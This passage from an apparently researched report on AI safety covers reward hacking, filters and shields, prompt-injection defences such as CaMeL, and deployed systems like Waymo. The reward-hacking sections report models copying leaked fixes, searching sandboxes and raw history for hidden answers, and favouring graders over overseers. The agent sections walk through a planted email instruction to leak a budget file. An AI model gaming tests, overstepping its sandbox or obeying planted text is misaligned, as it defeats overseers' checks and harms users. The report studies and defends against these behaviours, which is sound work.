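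Charles Ofria, who studied evolving computer programs, wanted to prevent mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied too quickly. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs. When Ofria made those inputs match the main environment's, the programs began to use their faster copying method only at random, so some passed the test by luck. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy described earlier, although the programs could not plan.

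The collection contains stories that researchers found memorable, so it can't be used to estimate how often searches exploit their simulators. But it does show that a search doesn't need to be intelligent to find a gap that its designers missed.

### Sudden shifts with capability

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable learners exploit flawed rewards more. They used four environments (traffic control, epidemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game) and nine rewards that differed from what the designer wanted. They varied the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. The last two are properties of the agent's body rather than its policy.

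More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the intended task. In some cases the change was abrupt. In one task, which involved cars joining a motorway, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but networks above a certain size learned to hold them on the slip road so that motorway traffic could keep moving fast. This raised the average speed, but the cars on the slip road did not complete their journeys.

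Testing only the smaller networks would have given no warning of this. However, all the networks in the experiment were small and specialised, and the flaws in their rewards were never corrected, whereas developers of current systems can find and repair such flaws or train systems not to exploit them.

### Newer models and leaked answers

Developers now train language models to repair software. The model receives a project as it stood before a known fix and earns reward if its own repair passes hidden tests. The environment should withhold the known fix, but the project's version history sometimes still contains it. A model that copies the fix is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

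*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at five sets of tasks. An attempt counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the model had deliberately used a specific shortcut that affected its grade. The results below are for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. A task counts if any successful attempt at it was a violation.

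| Model | Developer | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

Violations therefore rose steeply and then nearly vanished in newer models. Counting only passed tasks explains little of the fall. A model that stops copying an answer may fail the task and drop out of the comparison, and Fable 5.1 did pass 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had committed violations on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the violation rate was still 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1.

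The models did not all have the same access to the network or to version histories, so Luo and colleagues treat the figures as descriptions rather than measurements of a model's character. If the leaks were still open to GPT-6 Astra, its figure of zero reflects a change in the policy, and another policy could still use them. If some had been closed, the environment explains part of the result.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models' scores in a standard set-up with their scores in a stricter one that blocks such shortcuts. It found that reward hacking was far more common in newer models, though GPT models did not show the same increase. This conflicts with the jump from 2% to 68% above, perhaps because the set-ups and models differed. The pass rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 91% to 82% in the stricter set-up. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported that its own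 model had the largest gap between the two set-ups on SWE-Bench Pro.

Other tests show that capable models need not exploit flaws. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate among several listed models, at 88.5%, and an exploit rate of zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the original V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the comparison between the two DeepSeek models suggestive evidence about the effect of training. It warns against pooling rates from different tests or attributing them to scale, since opportunities to cheat vary by task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted flaws in 21 games, likewise found that a model's readiness to exploit one type of flaw did not predict its readiness to exploit another.

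### Attempts against a closed environment

A model may look for a leaked answer even where none exists. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects. Before the tests, Gui removed later changes from the project histories, blocked network access and made the files read-only. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer on some tasks.

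The models typically began with honest work. When it stalled, they searched the project history for later versions, then the history's raw storage for deleted material, and finally the rest of the computer. They rarely did this on easy tasks. The sandbox held throughout, so a record of successful exploits would have been empty. Gui points out that on a developer's own machine, the same searches would reach home directories and passwords.

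Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The study examined only finished models, so it cannot confirm where the shortcut came from. More direct evidence comes from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which trained language models in four games with different loopholes. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being instructed to.

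Repairing an environment after an exploit can take more than blocking that exploit. One patch by Luo and colleagues stopped the recorded exploit but left the same information within reach by another route, so they ran new attempts after each repair. None of the attempts they evaluated against the final patches reached the protected information, and every new pass was legitimate. This is evidence that careful maintenance can work, at least against the models they tried.

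### Relying on a filter

A filter that blocks dangerous actions can also prevent a learner from finding out that they are dangerous. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described "shields", programs that replace unsafe actions with safe ones during reinforcement learning. They noted that if the learner gets the ordinary reward for an action the shield replaced, its final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

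The cart's zero covariance is an example of this. Suppose the untrained policy requests full speed in half of its encounters with people. With a perfect filter and no penalty, it may still request full speed that often after a million deliveries, and nobody watching the cart would notice. If the hospital then switches off the filter, the cart has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten encounters without passing someone at full speed.

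Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, give the same reason for leaving their filter off during training. The filter corrects unsafe commands before they take effect, which hides violations from the learner. The same command may also have different results depending on the filter's state, which makes it harder to learn what each command does. They instead ended a training run whenever the policy broke a limit, and used the filter only in deployment.

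Huang and colleagues, by contrast, kept their energy tank on during both training and use. But their reward also penalises excessive force and energy use, which can give the learner some of the information the tank would otherwise hide.

### Learning the limit

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a robot had to feel its way through a maze by touching the walls. At each step, its policy chose a small movement and how stiffly the arm should resist being pushed. Every policy had to keep contact force below 40 newtons. Some were also trained with an energy budget, and some with a limit on how fast they could use that energy. The table shows results from 300 simulated runs for each type of training, without the filter and under the limits used in training.

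| Limits on energy in training | Average success | Runs that exceeded the budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not counted |
| 8 joules | 99.3% | 0 |
| 4 joules | 91.3% | 26 |
| 8 joules, at no more than 0.7 watts | 62% | 7 |

The policies with an energy budget mostly learned to stay within it, but with the tight budget they still exceeded it in almost 9% of runs. The rate limit made the task much harder, and success varied widely between training runs. In the last row, most of the failed runs broke no limit, so the robot must have failed to reach the exit for other reasons.

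Zhang and colleagues then gave every policy the same limits of 6 joules and 0.5 watts. Without the filter, the policy trained without energy limits consistently drew energy too fast. With the filter, no policy broke an energy limit, and most completed the maze in nearly every run. This improvement comes partly from the scoring, because breaking a limit counted as a failure and the filter makes that impossible. But the runs also showed that the filter did not stop the robot from finishing. The policy trained without energy limits also used up its energy budget faster than the others, so it would have less left for a longer maze.

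The comparison supports using both training, so that the policy rarely reaches the limit, and a filter, to guarantee that the limit holds. But it doesn't directly measure how much a policy comes to rely on the filter, because none of these policies was trained with the filter and then run without it.

In 2023, Steven Carr, Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Ufuk Topcu reported that simulated agents that could observe only part of their surroundings remained safe when the shield was switched off after initial training. So shielded training can make an agent rely on the shield, but doesn't always. One possible explanation is that an agent learns a good route that happens to avoid the hazard. For example, a hospital cart whose quickest route to the pharmacy never passes the stairs will stay away from them without a shield, but if the pharmacy moves, the new quickest route might pass them.

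Even a penalty for each intervention usually makes interventions less frequent without guaranteeing that none will be needed. If the penalty reduces the cart's requests for full speed from 50% of encounters to 1%, the chance of at least one such request in 100 encounters is still about 63%.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

One remedy for a learner that exploits its environment is to train it in many environments, so that no single exploit earns reward in all of them. But the forum post *Physics of RL* presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because trying to work out what earns reward is a strategy that can work across environments.

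Counting practice runs shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training runs, and each run spent practising a general strategy in one environment counts as half a run of practice in any other. With a single environment, the general strategy and a trick that works only there can each get 1,000 runs of practice. If the runs are split evenly across 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10 runs, while the general strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.5 × 990, or 505, in each environment.

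*Physics of RL* presents a more detailed model of this kind, which tracks how often a system reasons about reward in each environment, how well it performs with and without such reasoning, and how far each of these carries over to other environments. Within a single environment, reward-seeking reasoning can take over because it performs better from the start or because it improves faster. In the simulations, the rarer this reasoning was at first, the more environments it needed to take over, but with enough variety it could do so even when it started out very rare.

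The result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and that skill at it carries over at least as well as other skills do. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that practice at the task itself does not improve performance with reward-seeking reasoning. Readers also pointed out that arithmetic works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore also favour careful reading and checking one's work. Experiments are needed to determine which general strategy gains most.

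*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for such questions called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

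A trait can also spread without causing any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the Price equation to a small simulated policy whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. It kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. In a training environment with leaks, a habit of searching the whole computer might spread this way alongside the persistence that solves hard problems.

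### Siding with the grader

A policy that does what its designers want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the designers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for telling them apart. The researchers applied it to checkpoints (saved stages) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capability, without safety training.

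1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Train each copy on invented documents about what people want and what the grader rewards. In one set, for example, OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty and the grader rewards completing the task. The other set reverses this.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The copy that read the first set should act more honestly than the other copy if the model follows the leadership, and less honestly if it follows the grader. The direction of the difference therefore shows whose preference has more influence. The researchers did not just state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

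One task forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any documents, so the belief that completion is rewarded did not create the behaviour, though the opposite belief almost removed it.

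The trend also appeared on questions with no moral content, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average over 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the balance between them changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results are strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected behaviour, but they come from one OpenAI training run and one deliberately altered model. Models that also have safety training may differ.

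Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader. This complicates tests that remove a filter, because a policy might keep to the old limit only while it believes something is still checking. The cart's designers could adapt the method by training one copy of its policy to believe the speed filter is active and another to believe nobody monitors its speed. If only the second copy requests full speed near people, the policy has learned when the limit applies but would not keep to it when it believes nobody is monitoring it.

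## Experiments that restrict a language model's tools and data

If a policy obeys a limit only when it believes it is being monitored, people need a limit that holds either way. For a language-model agent, developers can try to build such limits into the software that carries out the model's actions. Most experiments on this concern prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in data the model reads so that it follows them instead of the user's.

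### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies details such as an address and an attachment. Surrounding software reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model gives its final answer. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) treats these extra stages as the main difference between an agent and a model that answers a question in one pass.

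Suppose an office assistant that runs on a language model can read email, open files and send email. Its user asks it to summarise the latest email from Dana, a client, and to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in that email. The email includes a forwarded thread in which someone other than Dana has planted an instruction to forward the company's budget file to an outside address. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text, and that no known method makes a model reliably obey the request but not the email. If the model obeys the planted instruction, it writes one call to open the budget file and another to send it, and the software carries out both.

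Here the software serves as the assistant's body. If the assistant has no tool that can send anything, no text it writes can send the budget, just as no command can push the cart past its top speed on a level floor. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trend towards separating an agent's "brain" from its "hands" in this way, so that safety depends on the system's structure rather than on instructions to the model.

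The comparison with a gearbox fails partly because a gearbox has one function, while tools can be combined. Opening a file and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that does both can leak a budget. Ten tools allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, even before counting the different arguments each call can take. Jing and colleagues point out that a sequence can be unsafe even if every call in it looks harmless.

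An agent can also use some tools to create new ones. If the assistant can run code on a computer with internet access, it can write a program that uploads the budget, so removing the email tool would not prevent the leak. Unless every tool has a narrow function, a list of tools doesn't show what an agent can do.

### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, sometimes with large gains. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for attacks through a web browser, which succeeded 49.36% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% of the time against its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

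Persistent attackers can still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before writing their attack, which gave them more information than most real attackers have. Successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

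More capable models are sometimes less resistant to attacks. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A low rate may simply mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Flash Lite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for Pro.

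Training therefore makes the assistant less likely to forward the budget. But this protection is part of the policy, so a company that switches to another model has to test for it again.

### Taking away permissions

If the software gives the assistant no access to the finance folder through any tool, the planted instruction cannot make any model forward the budget. This is the principle of least privilege, discussed earlier under computer security. The planted text could still cause the assistant to send the minutes to the wrong address, because the user's request requires permission to send them.

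Permissions are hard to choose before anyone knows what a task will involve. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks and 560 attack tests covering shopping, software projects and daily life. In every task, the agent has to change its plan partway through and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. A defence called Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary before the agent starts the task. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.2%, but task success without an attack fell from 53.3% to 8.3%, because the filter often removed tools that the agent needed later.

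### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code line by line. For the request about Dana's email, it works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
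2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter asks a second, quarantined model, which can answer questions but has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules and allows or refuses the call. A rule can also require the user's approval.

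The planning model's program might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Dana")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this email", email)
address = ask_quarantined("Where should the minutes go?", email)
minutes = open_file("Monday minutes")
send_email(to=address, attachment=minutes)
show_user(summary)
```

The planted instruction cannot add a step that opens the budget, because the planning model finished the program before the email was opened. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. Even with the division, the planted text can still influence the quarantined model's answers. If that model returns the outsider's address instead of Dana's, the program sends the minutes to the outsider.

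CaMeL's labels are meant to close this gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case in which an address keeps its "untrusted" label after the quarantined model extracts it from an email. A rule can then require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to such an address. The table gives this report's own comparison of the safeguards so far.

| Safeguard | Budget goes to the outsider | Minutes go to the outsider | Summary misleads the user |
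|---|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| No access to the finance folder | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
| Program written before reading the email | Planted text cannot cause it | Possible | Possible |
| The same program, with labels and rules | Planted text cannot cause it | Only if the user approves | Possible |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis, examines a simple two-model agent that has private notes and reads an email. With labels, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, which amounts to the noninterference condition described earlier. The exception is that an attacker who can see the contents of refused calls may learn about the notes, though seeing only which tool the software refused reveals nothing.

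*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists further gaps. CaMeL trusts the first prompt, does not prevent manipulated output, and can leak information through timing and other side channels.

### What a fixed plan costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, an older benchmark, with comparable task performance. A fixed plan suits most AgentDojo tasks, because only six of the 97 require the agent to replan. Every task in AgentDyn requires replanning. The results below are for GPT-4o.

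| Defence | How it works | Task success without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can recognise it | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Follows a program written in advance | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's 0% attack success rate on AgentDyn is not an achievement, because an agent that stops without completing any tasks would also score 0%. A fixed plan that failed on every task requiring replanning could still complete up to 94% of AgentDojo's tasks, but none of AgentDyn's. Real work probably falls between the two benchmarks in how often it requires replanning.

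Li and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. It completed 55% of tasks, with an attack success rate of 9%. Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from, completed only 10% of tasks, with an attack success rate of 11.9%, so most of the improvement was in task completion. Li and colleagues consider this type of training a more practical defence, though it offers no guarantee.

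Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attack tests on each of five models. CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, although two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the drop. Against GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL. The tests used CaMeL without any rules about data, so they measured only the protection from the fixed plan.

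On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, and the experimenters also had to add descriptions of what each tool returns. Stronger models are probably better at writing such code, so CaMeL should reduce task success less if models keep improving, which is a point in its favour.

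All the attacks that still succeeded used the same weakness. Each agent follows CaMeL's design, but requests between agents can carry outside text to a planning model. Suppose a coordinating agent summarises Dana's email and asks a mail agent to send the summary to a colleague. The coordinator's program inserts the summary into that request, and the mail agent's planning model reads the whole request as if it came from its user. If a planted instruction survived in the summary, the planning model may add a step to the mail agent's program.

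Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any such system has this weakness if it includes more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, and if users can ask agents to pass results along. To fix it, they send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. No attack succeeded after this change, which lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average.

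### Checking data flows as the agent works

Environment Steering, from September 2026, lets the agent replan freely and checks each action just before it happens. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, store the state of the agent's work as database tables, with one table for each tool's inputs and another for its outputs. Each tool call then goes through these steps:

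1. The software treats the call as a proposed new row in the tool's input table.
2. It compares the row with declared rules, which can refer to the user's request and to earlier results. A rule might require that a product in the shopping cart come from the user's own order history.
3. If the row passes, the software runs the tool.
4. If it fails, the software blocks the call and tells the model which rule it broke, which records matter and which sources it may use. The model can then try again.

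One AgentDyn task is to buy a smart watch. Five of its six rules block web browsing, web forms, emails, money transfers and password changes, none of which the task needs. The sixth lets the agent add a product to the cart only if that product appears in search results about smart watches.

Summers and colleagues compared Environment Steering with nine other defences on AgentDyn, using the open model Qwen3 235B. With six of the nine, including CaMeL, few attacks succeeded, but the model also completed few tasks. The other three left attack and task success rates close to the undefended level. With Environment Steering, the model completed 61% of tasks and the attack success rate was 0%.

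The feedback explains much of the difference in task success. Compared with the undefended agent, task success was 36.2 percentage points lower when the software ended a task at the first violation, 10.5 points lower when it only announced the violation, and 6.5 points higher when it gave specific feedback. Attack success was close to zero in all three versions, so the security came from the rules rather than the feedback.

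Some of that help may have come from a stronger model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote the rules and their messages after reading each task. In the smart-watch task, a message about a blocked email also includes advice to search for a watch, add it to the cart and check out. A fairer comparison would give the undefended agent the same advice.

The 0% is also not a guarantee. Dana's email contains both the right address and the outsider's, so a rule that the address must appear in the email would allow either one. AgentDyn's attacks similarly plant instructions in a document that also contains information the agent needs. For these attacks, Environment Steering uses a language model to judge whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent, and that model can be wrong.

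The AgentDyn tests used a single, widely known attack wording, and Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the newest models. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have broken several defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Testing Environment Steering against attackers who adapt to it would provide much stronger evidence.

Across five open models and four benchmarks, the method reduced average attack success from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. On the largest part of AgentDojo, average task success rose by 12.7 points, but it fell for Kimi K2.5 because some rules were too strict.

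Each AgentDyn task needed three to 12 rules, and people had to correct a first set of examples. Retries and checks by a language model add computation at run time. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and concluded that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computation.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL requires its users to write and maintain rules. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, still finds such rules hard to think through and doubts that ordinary users can manage them. Asking users for approval instead works only if they read the requests, and people who receive too many tend to approve everything.

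Rules are necessary even without an attacker. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar assistant that moves a work meeting because its user has a medical appointment. The assistant then emails a colleague and reveals what the appointment is for. Doshi and colleagues would have developers list everyone the system affects, what each person could lose and which behaviour could cause the loss. In this case, that leads to two rules:

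- Details of an event are private to people who are not attending it, and the assistant may not email them such details.
- After every change to an event, the assistant must email each person attending.

Each tool's maker would label what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A wrong label could let a leak through, so companies would need a way to certify labels or would have to limit agents to tools from trusted suppliers. So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only in a formal model. A program searched all sequences of actions up to a set length and found leaks only when the rules were absent.

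They also argue that agents with narrow tasks are easier to secure, because developers can state precisely what safety requires. A paper by 11 researchers at companies and universities reaches a similar conclusion, and its design patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025) introduces these patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

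CaMeL's rules examine one tool call at a time, but some requirements concern a whole task. For example, a company may want its security assistant to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. The check assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

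The hardest part is that the same call can be right or wrong. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of deleting a file, which may be a routine clean-up or sabotage depending on who asked for it and why. Blocking all outside instructions does not solve this, since a recipe's oven temperature is also an instruction from a stranger. They propose four conditions:

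- The agent's work as a whole serves a goal that the user set and that the system permits.
- Each action serves that goal.
- Instructions come from an authorised source.
- Information flows only to places with permission to receive it.

Their formula makes an exception to the third condition for outside instructions when the resulting action serves the user's goal. But the second condition already requires every action to serve that goal, so the third excludes nothing more. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a cooking assistant which of the user's payment methods to charge for the ingredients. They call this a violation, but their formula would permit it because the purchase serves the user's goal.

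The address for the minutes raises the same problem, because the user asked for the minutes to be sent somewhere. A rule therefore has to specify which details may come from outside text, such as the oven temperature, and which must come from the user, such as the payment method. Someone or something also has to judge whether an action serves the goal. Siu and colleagues define this judgement as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, for example with another language model.

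### Harm through permitted calls

The attacks in the CaMeL and Environment Steering experiments came from outside text, and none of the tests gave the agent's own model a harmful goal. A harmful planning model in CaMeL could write the outsider's address directly into its program. CaMeLoT, for example, labels anything the planner writes out in full as trusted, and this labeling makes sense only if the planner serves the user. A rule that limits recipients to the user's contacts would stop this call under any planner, but a harmful planner could still send Dana minutes with a false figure.

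To measure this risk, experimenters could train a planner to pursue a hidden goal, leave the rules in place and record the worst outcome it achieves through permitted calls. They would have to repeat the test with each more capable model. Records of agents in real systems, covered in the next section, give some evidence of what models do without such training.

Harmful requests from an authorised user are a separate problem. Summers and colleagues state that their method trusts users and the people who write rules. Permissions can stop an employee from using the assistant to read salaries they have no right to see. But if the user asks the assistant to send Dana a threat, the address is trusted and the text comes from the user, so a rule about data flows gives no grounds for blocking it. In the framework of Siu and colleagues, the model's safety training determines which goals are permitted,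 so protection against harmful requests from users depends on the policy.

An assistant's advice can cause harm even without a harmful tool call. Suppose the planted text affects only the summary, where the assistant now writes that Dana's company has changed its bank account. The user then pays the next invoice into the new account through the bank's website, so the assistant's software has no call to block. Showing that the claim came from an unverified email would help if the user then phoned Dana before paying.

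## Records of deployed and tested AI systems

Records of AI systems in use cover conditions that no experimenter designed, including streets, patients and computer networks, but they don't separate the effects of the policy from those of its surroundings.

### Where a driverless car may go

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, places or tasks in which it is allowed to operate. The domain of Waymo's driverless taxis varies by city. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. In the other eight, as long as something outside the driving policy keeps the cars off freeways, no driving policy can cause a freeway crash.

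Waymo has a strong safety record inside these limits. The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be chance.

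On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

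The good crash record and the ban are compatible. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count as crashes. Cars could enter closed lanes every week without changing the 82% figure, as long as none of them hit a worker.

A map can keep a car off every freeway, but not out of a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago. Traffic cones don't physically block the car, so staying out depends on the policy recognising them and responding correctly. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, made changes and resumed gradually from late July, but its cars still entered construction zones. The ban replaced the policy's judgement with a constraint, but it also ended all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

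### Good driving or easy roads

A low crash rate can come from good driving or from a favourable choice of roads. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a difference between two averages, and this report applies it here. For each type of road, let h be the human crash rate and a the automated one. Let p be the share of human miles on that type of road and q the share of automated miles. Then, summing over road types,

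Σ p h − Σ q a = Σ q (h − a) + Σ (p − q) h

The left side is the gap between the two average crash rates. The first sum on the right is the part due to fewer crashes on the same roads, and the second is the part due to driving on different roads. The numbers below are invented.

| Crashes per million miles | Easy roads | Hard roads | Share of miles on easy roads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 5 | 50% | 3.0 |
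| Automated cars | 0.5 | 2.5 | 90% | 0.7 |

The automated cars crash half as often as people on either type of road, but their average crash rate across both is 77% lower than people's. How the cars drive accounts for 0.7 of the 2.3-crash difference, and which roads they drive on accounts for the other 1.6.

Waymo's comparison with similar human drivers is meant to remove the second sum. How well it does so depends on how finely it sorts the miles by place and time, because risk can differ greatly between two streets in the same city, or on one street between rush hour and four in the morning. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so adding freeway miles could improve an unadjusted average even if the cars handled closures badly.

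Even the first sum reflects more than the policy, including the car's body, such as sensors that look in every direction, and the remote staff who help when a car has trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. Many different policies therefore drove the 270 million miles, and some are no longer in use.

A regulator deciding whether to permit the cars on freeways or in snow needs to know how much of their safety comes from the driving policy and how much from easy roads, because the advantage of easy roads disappears once the cars leave them. A passenger who takes the same streets tomorrow benefits from both and does not need to separate them.

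A randomised trial could separate the effect of the driver from that of the environment. A taxi app would randomly assign trips that either kind of car could serve to driverless or human-driven cars, and give both the same route. The company would keep its software unchanged throughout. At the rates in the independent study, five million miles per group would produce about 20 crashes with human drivers and six with driverless cars. Using the same model of car in both groups would also remove most of the effect of the body.

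Such a trial would still include few construction closures. To test how cars handle them, testers could set up closures on a private track, or count how often a specialist behind the wheel has to steer a car away from one. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists on board, so it could count these interventions now.

### A short list of treatments

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to adults who have not seen a doctor. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system may choose only treatments applied to the skin. Anything else goes to the company's clinicians, as Nolla's chief medical adviser explains in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

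*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The details below come from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
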